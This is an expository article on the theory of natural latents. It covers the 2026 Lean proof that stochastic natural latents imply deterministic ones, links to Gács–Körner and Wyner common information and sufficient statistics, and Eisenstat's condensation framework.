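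- In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gave the proofs that a deterministic natural latent is the smallest mediator, the largest redund, and unique up to relabelling.
- The translatability theorem of September 2025 was published after the faulty proof, but Wentworth and Lorell derive it directly from Mediator Determines Redund and assume that Alice's latent is deterministic.
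- The counterexample with the million-bit channel and the method for computing a natural latent from three or more observables both date from 2024.

Wentworth and Lorell could no longer assume that the deterministic theorems cover everything the stochastic ones do. They had introduced their 2025 paper as a version they could now write "without sacrificing generality", and they had to add an update withdrawing that claim. They also lost the justification for a plan to take triples of variables found in data and compute the noise-free constraint behind them.

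### Is Kullback–Leibler divergence the right measure?

Wentworth and Lorell reacted partly by questioning how they measured errors. They first considered ignoring the latent and measuring only how badly a diagram predicts the observables. This fits the idea that we should judge a model by its predictions and not its internal variables, but it can't work for redundancy. The diagram X2 → X1 → Λ reproduces the true distribution of the observables whatever Λ is, so every latent would have zero error.

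They also proved a partial replacement for the resampling theorem. If we force the original distribution to fit one redundancy diagram and then the other, the divergence of the original from the result is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. But the failed proof needed the divergence of the resampled distribution, which averages over different events. In the warehouse, the original distribution contains no nights when the neighbour phones about alarm 2 alone, so an average over it leaves out those nights, which cause the problem.

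At the end of October 2025, Lorell repaired the resampling step by switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, the square root of this divergence is a true distance, so the legs of a route can be added up legitimately. If the original latent has redundancy errors ε1 and ε2 and a mediation error εmed, then resampling from X1 removes one redundancy error completely and leaves the others at no more than

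(2√ε1 + √ε2)² and (2√ε1 + √εmed)².

Each of these is at most five times ε1 + ε2 + εmed. The repair covered only the first step of the August proof. Lorell did not redo the steps that optimised and merged the latent, which had been worked out for errors in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

He was also unsure whether the theory should change its measure permanently. One reader thought that anyone who wants Kullback–Leibler divergence to be symmetric is probably using the wrong tool, since its purpose is to measure how much is lost by using a false distribution in place of the true one. Another replied that this loss is what should matter here, because minds will prefer the models that waste the fewest bits.

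The million-bit channel that works 1% of the time supports the second reader's view. By the Jensen–Shannon measure, a constant latent has a mediation error of 0.005 bits, although it leaves about 10,000 bits of dependence unexplained. The match latent also has Jensen–Shannon errors below 0.02 bits. So two latents could both be natural by this measure while one holds about 10,000 bits that the other lacks. Mediator Determines Redund rules this out under Kullback–Leibler divergence, but no comparable guarantee in bits is possible under Jensen–Shannon divergence.

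### Why the conjecture still looked true

Alfred and Jeremy kept working on the conjecture and reported in January 2026 that they still believed it. Part of the reason is that a noise-free latent is always available at a limited price. Any pair of observables has the constant and the two copies as latents, so the total error of the best noise-free latent is no more than the smallest of

I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1).

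A constant works as a noise-free natural latent with small error when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy of one observable does when they nearly determine each other. A noisy natural latent can therefore lack a noise-free counterpart only in cases between these two.

The worst case they found was a pair of fair bits that disagree about 11% of the time. The constant and the copy both have a total error of 0.50 bits, and no noise-free latent does better. A noisy latent has a smaller total error. When the bits agree, it takes their shared value with probability 95% and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it is a fair coin toss. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and its redundancy errors are about 0.10 bits each, for a total of 0.275. The best noise-free total is thus 1.82 times as large. As with the two flips of a coin of unknown bias, noise doesn't seem to reduce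 the total error once the bits disagree more than a quarter of the time.

For pairs of fair bits, Alfred and Jeremy had an almost complete proof that 1.82 is the maximum ratio. They had shown that small changes to their noisy latent make it worse, but they had not ruled out that a very different one does better. Tens of hours of automated search over other two-valued and three-valued observables found no higher ratio, though the searches over larger tables were less reliable because the optimiser kept getting stuck.

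A reader's counterexample rules out the most obvious way to finish the proof, which was to show that every noisy latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of the three quantities above. Let X1 and X2 be random strings of 2k bits that agree on the first k bits and are independent on the rest. The shared half has zero error as a natural latent, while I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) are all k bits. The first block table is the case k = 1, with the block as the shared bit. Proving the result therefore requires finding latents that keep part of an observable and discard the rest, and the number of ways to do that grows very quickly with the size of the table.

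### The Lean proof of August 2026

Alfred and Jeremy had speculated that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof of the conjecture. He had spent about a month experimenting with language models that write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check.

The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. It guarantees a function Γ = f(X1, X2) such that, for every latent Λ,

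I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)],

and it holds with C = 1771. The theorem compares sums of errors, whereas the bounty asked about each error separately. Converting it costs a factor of three, because three errors of ε add up to 3ε.

A reader working with Anthropic's Claude Fable soon reduced the constant to 698, and a later contribution reduced it to 96. A construction with a ratio of 1.948 then showed that 1.82 isn't the true maximum and that the earlier searches had missed worse cases. The best possible constant therefore lies between 1.948 and 96, and Lorell expects it to be between about 2 and 5.

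Another reader, working mainly with GPT-5.6, proved a version for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The proof covers latents that any single observable determines, latents that need all the observables but one, and every case in between.

Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from its definitions, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a language model can quietly change the meaning of a text while translating it into Lean, so that Lean accepts a proof of something else. They are mainly concerned with people who use Lean to vouch for an argument written in prose. Lorell published no prose argument, so only the definitions and the final statement need to match the conjecture. One reader was well placed to check this because he had written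 his own formal version of the conjecture, without AI, before Lorell's proof appeared. He derived his version from Lorell's files with a small amount of extra code.

He also ran the result through a checker built to resist deliberately deceptive proofs. This was a sensible precaution, because Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, had recently accepted a false one. The false proof, which a computer scientist published in July 2026, was a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture produced with AI assistance. de Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report that isolated it. Exploiting the bug required code that bypassed Lean's normal checks, and the false proof got past the main independent checker only because an outdated version of that checker had an unrelated bug.

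### A stronger version that fails

The theorem allows the noise-free latent Γ to trade one kind of error for another. One reader disliked this and wanted a version in which Γ explains at least as much of the dependence between the observables as the noisy latent Λ does, and has a redundancy error at most a fixed multiple of Λ's.

A noisy latent shows that this is false. For the two bits that disagree 11% of the time, let Λ be a copy of X1 with probability 1% and blank otherwise. Λ explains 1% of the dependence, so its mediation error is 1% lower than the constant's, and its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. The constant explains none of the dependence, so it no longer qualifies. Every other noise-free latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.50 bits, 100 times as much. If Λ copied X1 with probability one in a million instead, the ratio would be a million.

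The noisy latent does better here because it randomly mixes two noise-free ones, the copy and the constant, while a noise-free latent has to be one or the other. The failure is narrow, though. If Γ may leave slightly more dependence unexplained than Λ does, by some fixed amount, the constant qualifies again once the probability of copying is small enough. The reader who had wanted the stronger version accepted the counterexample and then looked for a weaker version that might be true.

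### What a proof without an explanation is worth

Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that in software verification, at least in theory, the contents of a proof are irrelevant once the statement is correct. Some of what Wentworth and Lorell wanted from the conjecture likewise requires only that a proof exist. They can now adopt the deterministic definition knowing that, up to a constant factor, it excludes no pair of observables that has a good stochastic natural latent. A researcher who finds three variables in a dataset that nearly mediate between one another knows that a corresponding noise-free latent exists.

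How useful the guarantee is depends on the constant C. For two equal chunks of gas, the temperature's two redundancy errors are about half a bit each, so they total about one bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a noise-free latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. Even a constant latent does better, with an error of about 30 bits, because that is all the information the chunks share. With C = 2, the bound would be 2 bits, so the noise-free latent would have to account for nearly everything the chunks share.

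The proof also doesn't show how to construct the latent. In principle one can try every way of grouping the cells of a table, but a table of 16 cells already has more than 10 billion groupings, so Lorell wants a constructive proof. The failed proof would have given more guidance, since it identified which values of a latent to merge.

A reader asked Lorell why such a simple statement had been so hard to prove, and offered two possible explanations. Either mathematicians lack an intermediate theory in which the proof would be short, or the conjecture is artificial and happens to be true. Lorell said he had no idea, and the proof doesn't settle which is right. He had not studied the inside of the proof closely, which he called both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean, and he declined to write it out in prose because he considered it unfit for people to read. A contributor to the discussion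 expected that a proof with a nearly optimal constant would reveal much more, because an argument that loses a factor of hundreds probably includes steps that have little to do with why the theorem holds.

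## How much of this was already known in statistics and information theory?

For two observables, nearly all of the exact theory of natural latents was known by 1974, and some of the approximate theory by 2012. Information theorists have asked since the 1970s what two correlated variables have in common, and their answers include both natural latent conditions. Statisticians had a related idea, the sufficient statistic, half a century earlier.

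### Sufficient statistics

Someone estimating a coin's bias from 1,000 flips can ignore their order and keep only the number of heads. A summary like this, which keeps all the information the data gives about the unknown quantity, is called a sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it. Wentworth's generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns sufficient statistics of a fixed size.

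The definition also works when the unknown quantity is another observable. Let T1 be the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2, which groups all values of X1 that imply the same probabilities for X2. In the block table, X1 = 1 and X1 = 2 both make X2 equally likely to be 1 or 2, so T1 is the block label. T1 always mediates between the observables, and X1 always determines it, so T1 is a natural latent exactly when X2 determines it too. In the leaky table, T1 is the block of X1, and the corresponding statistic T2 is the block of X2.

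### The largest variable that both sides can compute

In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner considered a long series of independent draws of the pair (X1, X2), where one observer sees only the X1 values and another sees only the X2 values. Without communicating, each observer writes down a string, and the two strings must almost certainly match. The Gács–Körner common information, K(X1;X2), is the largest number of bits of information per draw that such strings can contain.

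Gács and Körner proved that the observers can't approach the mutual information by exploiting statistical regularities over long runs. The best they can do is write down each draw's block label, which both observables determine with certainty. A variable that each observable determines is an exact redund, so K(X1;X2) is the entropy of the largest exact redund.

### The smallest variable that explains the dependence

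Aaron Wyner approached the question from the opposite direction in 1975. He considered two machines that receive the same random message but cannot communicate with each other. One must produce X1 and the other X2, with almost exactly the right joint distribution. Wyner's common information, W(X1;X2), is the number of bits per pair that the message needs. He proved that it equals the smallest value of I(X1,X2;Λ) among all exact mediators, the latents Λ that make X1 and X2 conditionally independent.

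Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of it that gets flipped 10% of the time. The best mediator resembles the type of coin in Alice's bag. Half the coins land heads 94.7% of the time and half 5.3%, so two flips of the same coin disagree 10% of the time. If p is the probability of disagreement and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, Wyner's formula, as *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives it, is

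W(X1;X2) = 1 + h(p) − 2h((1 − √(1 − 2p))/2).

For two fair bits that differ with probability p = 0.1, Wyner's common information is 0.873 bits, while the mutual information is 0.531 bits. The Gács–Körner common information is zero because all four combinations of the bits are possible.

Wyner believed he had found the right notion of common information. He objected that the Gács–Körner quantity depends only on which combinations of values are impossible. In *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a 1974 manuscript, Ahlswede and Körner (2006) replied that common information should never exceed the mutual information, and Wyner's can. They thought it meaningless to ask for the one right notion, because the answer depends on how the observers and encoders can communicate.

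Kumar, Li and El Gamal added a third measure in 2014. They required the two machines to reproduce the joint distribution exactly, and measured a mediator by its entropy, H(Λ), per pair over long blocks. This exact common information is never less than Wyner's. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* gives conditions under which the two are equal, but for the noisy bit the exact version is slightly larger, at about 0.890 bits.

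A mediator with lower entropy can carry more information about the observables. For a single noisy bit, the coin type has an entropy of 1 bit and carries 0.873 bits about the observables. Another mediator takes one value with probability 4/9, in which case both bits are 0. Otherwise the bits are independent, and each has a 10% chance of being 0. This mediator has a lower entropy, 0.991 bits, but carries more information, 0.948 bits.

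A forum post, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, uses the entropy measure for natural latents. It describes a natural latent as the case where the lowest entropy of any mediator equals the highest entropy of any redund. The post also proves that if any mediator is determined by every other mediator, then the one with the lowest entropy is. This condition fails for the noisy bit, where swapping 0 and 1 in the 0.991-bit mediator gives another mediator with the same entropy, and neither determines the other.

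### When the measures coincide

Mediator Determines Redund puts the Gács–Körner information below Wyner's. Let R be an exact redund and Λ an exact mediator. Then R is a function of Λ and also of the observables, so

H(R) = I(R;Λ) ≤ I(X1,X2;Λ).

This holds for the largest redund and the smallest mediator. The mutual information lies between the two. It is at least H(R), because both observables contain R. It is at most I(X1,X2;Λ), because anything X1 reveals about X2 must go through Λ. So

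K(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ W(X1;X2).

An exact natural latent exists if and only if K(X1;X2), I(X1;X2) and W(X1;X2) are equal. If N is a deterministic natural latent, then H(N) ≤ K(X1;X2) because N is a redund, and W(X1;X2) ≤ H(N) because N is a mediator. Since K ≤ I ≤ W always holds, all three equal H(N). The exact common information also equals H(N), because N is a mediator with that entropy.

For the converse, suppose first that K(X1;X2) = I(X1;X2), and let J be the block label. Since X1 determines J, and X2 does too, the chain rule gives

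I(X1;X2) = H(J) + I(X1;X2|J).

H(J) already accounts for all the mutual information, so the last term is zero and J mediates. J is therefore a natural latent.

Now suppose instead that W(X1;X2) = I(X1;X2). For any latent, the chain rule also gives

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The left side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors, and the right side is zero for Wyner's best mediator. Such a mediator is therefore an exact stochastic natural latent. By the argument about paths through the table, the block label is also an exact natural latent.

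In 1974, Ahlswede and Körner proved that Wyner's quantity equals the mutual information exactly when the Gács–Körner quantity does, and called the fact "somewhat surprising". Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, credit them with a list of four equivalent conditions. One is that some variable satisfies mediation and both stochastic redundancy conditions exactly, and another is that the block label mediates. The equivalence of these two gives the exact version of the conjecture that Lorell proved in 2026.

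Wang and colleagues also prove a version in terms of sufficient statistics. An exact natural latent exists if and only if T1 and T2 are the same variable, up to relabelling. If the block label mediates, all values of X1 within a block imply the same probabilities for X2, while values in different blocks allow different values of X2. So T1 is the block label, and by symmetry so is T2. Conversely, if T1 and T2 are the same variable, each observable determines it, and it mediates by definition. For the noisy bit, T1 is X1 and T2 is X2. They disagree 10% of the time, so no exact natural latent exists.

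Sufficient statistics also simplify the calculations. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) contains proofs that replacing each observable by a sufficient statistic for the other changes neither the Gács–Körner nor the Wyner information. For the leaky table this leaves two block labels that disagree 1% of the time, so Wyner's formula applies with p = 0.01. In bits:

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
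|---|---|---|---|
| Block table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky table | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Noisy bit, 10% flips | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two flips of a coin from Alice's bag | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |

In the last row, the type of coin in Alice's bag is Wyner's best mediator. The gap between 0.320 and 0.742 is the sum of that mediator's two stochastic redundancy errors, which are 0.211 bits each.

Wang and colleagues needed these results for cryptography. Suppose Alice must end up with X1 and Bob with X2, with the right joint distribution, and neither may learn more about the other's value than they can infer from their own. They can talk to each other but have no other source of shared randomness. If an exact natural latent exists, one of them draws and announces its value, and each then privately draws their own observable given that value. If none exists, the task is impossible. Pairs without a natural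 latent are useful for the same reason. For example, given a supply of noisy bits, Alice and Bob can carry out any secure two-party computation, provided both follow the protocol.

### Witsenhausen's result

The Gács–Körner theorem leaves open whether the two observers could agree on a small amount, such as one bit from a million draws. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that they usually can't. His proof uses the maximal correlation of X1 and X2, which is the highest correlation that a numerical function of X1 can have with a numerical function of X2. *HGR maximal correlation and the ratio of mutual informations* (2011) gives the formal definition. Both observables can determine the same non-constant variable only if their maximal correlation is 1. A long series of independent draws has the same maximal correlation as a single draw.

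For the noisy bit, the maximal correlation is 0.8. Suppose each observer must announce one fair bit based on everything they have seen. The two bits then have a correlation of at most 0.8, so they agree at most 90% of the time. The observers can reach 90% by announcing the first bit they each saw, and further draws would not help.

The maximal correlation is exactly 1 only if the table splits into blocks. For two normally distributed variables, it is below 1 unless they are perfectly correlated. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* describes the Gács–Körner information as the entropy of the functions of X1 that have a correlation of exactly 1 with some function of X2. In the leaky table, the block labels have a correlation of 0.98, and the Gács–Körner information is zero.

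*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, one of two forum posts by the same writer linking natural latents to common information, calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a table of randomly chosen probabilities has no chance of producing one.

However, Witsenhausen's limit on long series applies only when every draw is independent of the others. Flips of one coin with an unknown bias are not independent, because they all depend on the same bias. If the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the numbers of heads in two batches of n flips have a correlation of n/(n + 2), or 0.998 for batches of 1,000. The correlation approaches 1 as the batches grow but never reaches it.

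### The three errors before natural latents

Information theorists also knew that the Gács–Körner quantity does not count variables that are almost common to both sides. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) illustrates this with the same leaky table, using a general leak δ in place of 1%. The Gács–Körner information drops from 1 bit to 0 for any positive δ.

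They called a pair of observables "perfectly resolvable" if some variable Q satisfies H(Q|X1) = H(Q|X2) = 0 and I(X1;X2|Q) = 0. These are the exact conditions for a deterministic natural latent. To measure how far other pairs are from this case, they defined the tension of a pair given Q as the three numbers

I(X2;Q|X1), I(X1;Q|X2) and I(X1;X2|Q).

These are the three errors of a stochastic natural latent, and the set of values they can jointly take describes every approximate natural latent over the pair.

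They also gave the two redundancy errors a practical meaning by adding to the Gács–Körner setting a helper who sees both observables and can send each observer a message. Over a long series of draws, the two redundancy errors of Q are the numbers of bits per draw that the helper must send to the two observers so that both can write down the same string, one that captures as much about the observables as Q does. To agree on the block of X1 in the leaky table, the observer of X2 needs 0.081 bits per draw and the other observer needs none.

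Several facts about natural latents follow from their results. Suppose that two distributions never differ by more than ε in the probability they assign to any event. Then, if we keep the rule that defines a latent fixed, each of its three errors changes by at most

2h(ε) + ε log2 m

bits between the distributions, where m is the number of values of the larger observable. For the million-bit channel that Alice thinks works 1% of the time, the second term is 10,000 bits, which is the mediation error of Bob's constant latent under Alice's probabilities.

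They also proved a special case of the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture. If two of a latent's three errors are exactly zero, there is a noise-free latent for which those two errors are also zero and the third is no larger than the original's.

Their 2012 work also contains the identity used above to link the sum of the redundancy errors to Wyner's information. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the identity again and calls it perhaps the nicest result in the post.

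*Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) proposes a relaxed version of the Gács–Körner quantity that a neural network can estimate from samples. The method also separates the information two variables share from the information unique to each.

### What looks new

No information theorist seems to have published an opinion on how original the natural latent theorems are. Wentworth and Lorell cite five works in their 2025 paper: Quine's paper, a textbook on causality and three sources on neural networks. None is about common information. When they introduced natural latents in 2023, they described good handling of approximation as the main gain over their own earlier work.

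The comparison with Gács, Körner and Wyner came from the forum where Wentworth and Lorell publish. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* matches redundancy with the Gács–Körner quantity and mediation with Wyner's. It argues that the classical results show why the theory of natural latents has to be about approximation, not that they make the theory unnecessary. One reader welcomed the link and suggested a further connection to Correlation Explanation, a method that searches data for latents of limited size with as little mediation error as possible. Wentworth and Lorell do not seem to have replied.

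The error bounds are partly new. A reader who re-proved Mediator Determines Redund as an exercise needed only standard inequalities of information theory. Inequalities that connect the errors of different latents are not new either. Csirmaz uses one from 2002, by Makarychev and colleagues, according to which the three errors of any latent add up to at least

I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|U) − I(X1;X2|V) − I(U;V)

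for any two other variables U and V. If U and V each explain almost all the dependence and are almost independent of each other, then no latent over that pair is close to natural. Mediator Determines Redund gives the intuition, since a good redund would have to be nearly a function of both U and V, and so nearly constant. What Wentworth and Lorell add is a direct bound on the uncertainty about one latent given another, and a system of diagrams that keeps track of errors for any number of observables.

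The "if and only if" theorem about two agents addresses a different question from the older work. Gács and Körner's observers see different halves of the data and try to write down the same thing, while Wentworth and Lorell's agents agree about the probabilities of all the data but explain them with different latents. In the coding problems, an engineer chooses the mediator, so nobody needs to ask what every possible mediator has in common. Once that question is asked, the proof is short. The question is new, and so is the idea that an agent can use the answer to work out which of its concepts it can safely use with unfamiliar agents.

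The universal-constant theorem of 2026 is the clearest addition to information theory itself. In the older vocabulary, it shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of the two has a total tension at most 96 times the lowest total that any variable, noisy or not, can reach. The 1974 result covers only pairs for which that lowest total is zero, and the 2012 result covers only latents for which two of the errors are zero.

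In the discussion of *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, someone who worked on extending this result called it one of the trickier formal problems to come out of the area, but not particularly important for the natural abstractions programme compared with much of the other work.

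## What can be said when no natural latent exists?

The universal-constant theorem of 2026 promises a noise-free latent nearly as good as the best noisy one, but even the best one may be poor. This often happens when the parts of a system share information in pairs or small groups, with nothing common to all of them. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, and let

X1 = (a, b), X2 = (a, c), X3 = (b, c).

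Suppose all three observables exactly determine the same latent. X1 and X2 have only a in common, so the latent must be a function of a. But X3 is independent of a, so it can determine the latent only if the latent is constant. A constant latent leaves one bit of dependence between every pair of observables.

Allowing small errors doesn't make a natural latent possible. If each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about a latent Λ, then H(Λ|a) ≤ 2ε, because a mediates between X1 and X2. Λ also shares at most ε bits with a, because X3 nearly determines Λ and is independent of a. So Λ has at most 3ε bits of entropy, and X1 and X2 share at least 1 − 3ε bits given Λ. At least one of the errors must therefore be a quarter of a bit or more.

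Weak redundancy requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one observable is left out. The latent (a, b, c) satisfies this exactly, because any two observables reveal all three bits. It also satisfies mediation exactly, because the bits determine every observable. But it contains all the information in the system, and it combines three unrelated facts, each of which concerns only two of the observables.

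### One latent for each group

Condensation, which Eisenstat published in 2025, uses latent variable models that have one latent ΛA for every non-empty set A of observables. We can call A the latent's scope. Three observables have seven possible scopes and 36 have about 69 billion, so in a sensible model nearly all the latents are constants. The one firm requirement is that each observable is a function of the latents whose scopes include it. In the three-bit system, a has scope {1, 2}, b has scope {1, 3} and c has scope {2, 3}.

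Demski (2025), in a review called *Condensation*, pictures the latents as notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, ignoring storage and the clerk's thinking.

In the formal version, a query is a set B of observables, and the clerk fetches every latent whose scope overlaps B. The simple score adds up their entropies:

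σ(B) = Σ H(ΛA), over all scopes A that overlap B.

The conditioned score charges less for a latent that broader ones help to predict:

χ(B) = Σ H(ΛA | all latents whose scopes strictly contain A), over the same scopes.

The discount is legitimate because a clerk who fetches a narrow notebook always fetches the broader ones that cover it. A notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to explain differential equations if the notebook on differential equations is always on the desk too.

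The latents fetched must be enough to reconstruct the observables in B, so neither score can fall below H(XB), the joint entropy of those observables. A condensation is perfect if χ(B) = H(XB) for every query B. For the three-bit system, the scores of three possible models are, in bits:

| Query | Joint entropy | Three pairwise latents | One latent (a, b, c) | A copy of each observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
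| One observable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two observables | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

So the pairwise latents are a perfect condensation. The single latent that passed the weak natural latent test is wasteful for narrow queries, and the copies are wasteful for broad ones.

A reader of Demski's review objected that one notebook per question is always perfect. That would be true if visitors asked only one question at a time, but the table shows that it can fail when they ask several. Demski concedes that allowing several questions at once is hard to justify except by its results, since one could treat a pair of questions as a single longer question.

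A good model must also give each latent the right scope. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two words on that topic. The topic is an exact natural latent, and giving it scope {1, 2, 3} makes every score perfect. If its scope is {2, 3} instead, the first word's own latent must also include the topic, and a query about the first two words takes 4 bits when 3 would be enough.

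### When must two condensations agree?

Eisenstat proves that a latent variable model is a perfect condensation exactly when every observable in a latent's scope determines that latent, and the latents fit a Bayes net in which each latent's parents are the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own. These are the redundancy and mediation conditions applied to a hierarchy of latents.

An identity in the 2026 forum post *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* makes the connection plain. Let L be all the latents that a query B fetches. Then

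χ(B) − H(XB) = [χ(B) − H(L)] + H(L|XB).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the latents' true distribution from the Bayes net, and the second is the uncertainty that remains about the latents once the observables are known. Neither can be negative, so the score is perfect only if both are zero.

If two perfect condensations of the same observables have latents Λ and Γ, Eisenstat's agreement theorem implies that Λ⊇A and Γ⊇A are functions of each other for every scope A. Here Λ⊇A denotes the latent in Λ with scope A together with every latent in Λ whose scope contains A, and Γ⊇A is defined the same way.

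Two models' private latents need not match. In the first block table, one model can use the block label as the shared latent and "odd or even" as each observable's private latent. Another can use the same shared latent but make each private latent a full copy of its observable. Both have perfect conditioned scores, because a copy of X1 adds only one bit once the block is known. In both models, the block label and X1's private latent together carry the same information as X1.

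The proof applies Mediator Determines Redund several times. Take A = {1, 2, 3}:

1. Each of X1, X2 and X3 determines Λ⊇A, by the first condition.
2. Each observable is a function of the Γ latents that contribute to it. So the Γ latents that contribute to X1 determine Λ⊇A, and so do those that contribute to X2.
3. By the Bayes net, those two sets of Γ latents are independent given the latents they have in common, which contribute to both X1 and X2. Something that both sets determine must be a function of the common part.
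4. Repeating the step with X3 leaves only the Γ latents that contribute to all three observables, which are Γ⊇A.

With errors, each merge costs one conditional mutual information, so

H(Λ⊇A|Γ⊇A) ≤ Σ H(Λ⊇A|Xi) + (the Γ model's Bayes net errors),

where the sum runs over the observables in A and there is one Bayes net error for each merge. Eisenstat's general theorem is more flexible. As Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, one may try to recover a concept from a slightly larger set of the other model's latents, which also catches information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts.

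### A system that will not condense

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and X3 = X1 xor X2, so that X3 is 1 when the other two differ. A message, a random key and the resulting ciphertext are related this way. Any two of the three bits are independent, and together they determine the third.

In a perfect condensation, every observable in a latent's scope determines the latent. Any two of the three bits are independent, and a variable determined by each of two independent bits must be constant. So every latent with two or more observables in its scope would be constant, leaving only a private latent for each bit. Reading all three private latents would take 3 bits, but the system has only 2 bits of entropy, so no perfect condensation exists.

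Demski traces such failures to the fact that interaction information can be negative. For three observables, adding and subtracting scores isolates the entropy of the latent with scope {1, 2, 3}:

H(Λ123) = χ(1) + χ(2) + χ(3) − χ(12) − χ(13) − χ(23) + χ(123).

If every score were perfect, the three-bit system would give 6 − 9 + 3 = 0, which is right because nothing is common to all three observables. The xor system would give 3 − 6 + 2 = −1, which is impossible because a latent's entropy can't be negative. The xor system's scores can't all be nearly perfect either. The excesses over the joint entropy on the three single-bit queries and on the query about all three bits must add up to at least 1 bit, so at least one of the four is a quarter of a bit or more.

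The pair (X1, X2) still satisfies weak redundancy and mediation exactly, as (a, b, c) did in the three-bit system. A search for weak natural latents would therefore return the entire system as a latent in both cases, but the condensation scores distinguish the two systems.

### Concepts that take many observations

The first condition for a perfect condensation is as strict as strong redundancy, and a coin's bias fails it. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski 2026) gives the bias as the latent that condensation would find behind a series of flips, which is too strong if each flip is a separate observable. With a coin from Alice's bag, a query about one flip also retrieves the coin's type, so it takes 1.469 bits in total, while the flip has an entropy of 1 bit. More flips don't reduce that excess.

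Eisenstat's *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) describes a looser notion for such cases, called almost perfect condensation. It requires the model to have few latents. Any sufficiently large set of the observables in a latent's scope must nearly determine that latent and the broader latents above it. Any two families of latents that each include every broader latent above their members must be nearly independent given the latents they share.

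His example is a collection of dice, each with its own unknown bias. Each observation is the sum of two dice, each rolled once, and each die contributes to many observations. An observer learns little about either die from one sum, but can learn a die's bias from a large number of sums that involve it. Suppose Alice wants to recover the bias of die 1 from Bob's latents without using his latent for die 2. She takes all the observations that die 2 doesn't affect. Many of them still involve die 1, so they determine its bias, and Bob can produce them without his latent for die 2. She repeats this for each other latent of Bob's that she wants to leave out, then merges the results as in the proof above.

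The method has two requirements. The model must have few latents, because each latent that Alice leaves out adds an error. And no two latents may have nearly the same scope, because Alice must still be able to infer die 1's bias from the remaining observations. Eisenstat calls models that meet this second requirement well-separated. If both models are well-separated, their latents should pair off one to one. If neither is, each latent in one model should still be nearly a function of a few latents in the other. He hasn't yet published full statements or proofs of these results.

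A random walk shows why the latents in two models may not match one to one. A walker moves one step up or down at random, and the observables are its positions over time. One model takes the position at step 512 of 1,024 as its broadest latent, then the positions at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on down. Another first splits the walk at step 500. Both models satisfy the Bayes net condition exactly. The position at step 512 has about 5.5 bits of entropy, of which about 2.8 remain once the position at step 500 is known. Adding the position at a nearby later split point from the second model reduces this further. So each latent corresponds to a few in the other model, and Eisenstat asks whether that is the best one can do.

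Natural scenes present the same difficulty. A tree's overall shape affects a large region of an image, and a branch affects a smaller one. An observer who cannot see the region around the branch may not be able to infer the tree's shape, but the method requires recovering the tree without the branch's latent. Eisenstat suggests starting with simpler systems of this kind from statistical physics.

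### Are natural latents a special case?

Gillen and Chiang turn any strong natural latent into a condensation by giving it the widest scope, adding a copy of each observable as a private latent, and leaving all other latents constant. If the mediation and redundancy errors are at most ε, the conditioned scores exceed their minimum by at most 2ε. For example, the block of X1 in the leaky table gives an excess of 0.081 bits on a query about X2 and none on the other queries. Two exact natural latents become two perfect condensations, so by the agreement theorem each latent is a function of the other.

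The translatability theorem's guarantee also follows. The proof above uses only the redundancy of Alice's model and the Bayes net condition for Bob's. If Bob has one shared latent and a private copy of each of two observables, that condition is mediation, and the error bound is the same as in Mediator Determines Redund.

Gillen and Chiang pick a subset of the observables and collect every latent that contributes to more than one of them. Together, these latents form an approximate weak natural latent over the subset. In the three-bit system, this collection is (a, b, c). If the latents common to the whole subset carry nearly all the information its members share, those common latents form a strong natural latent over it.

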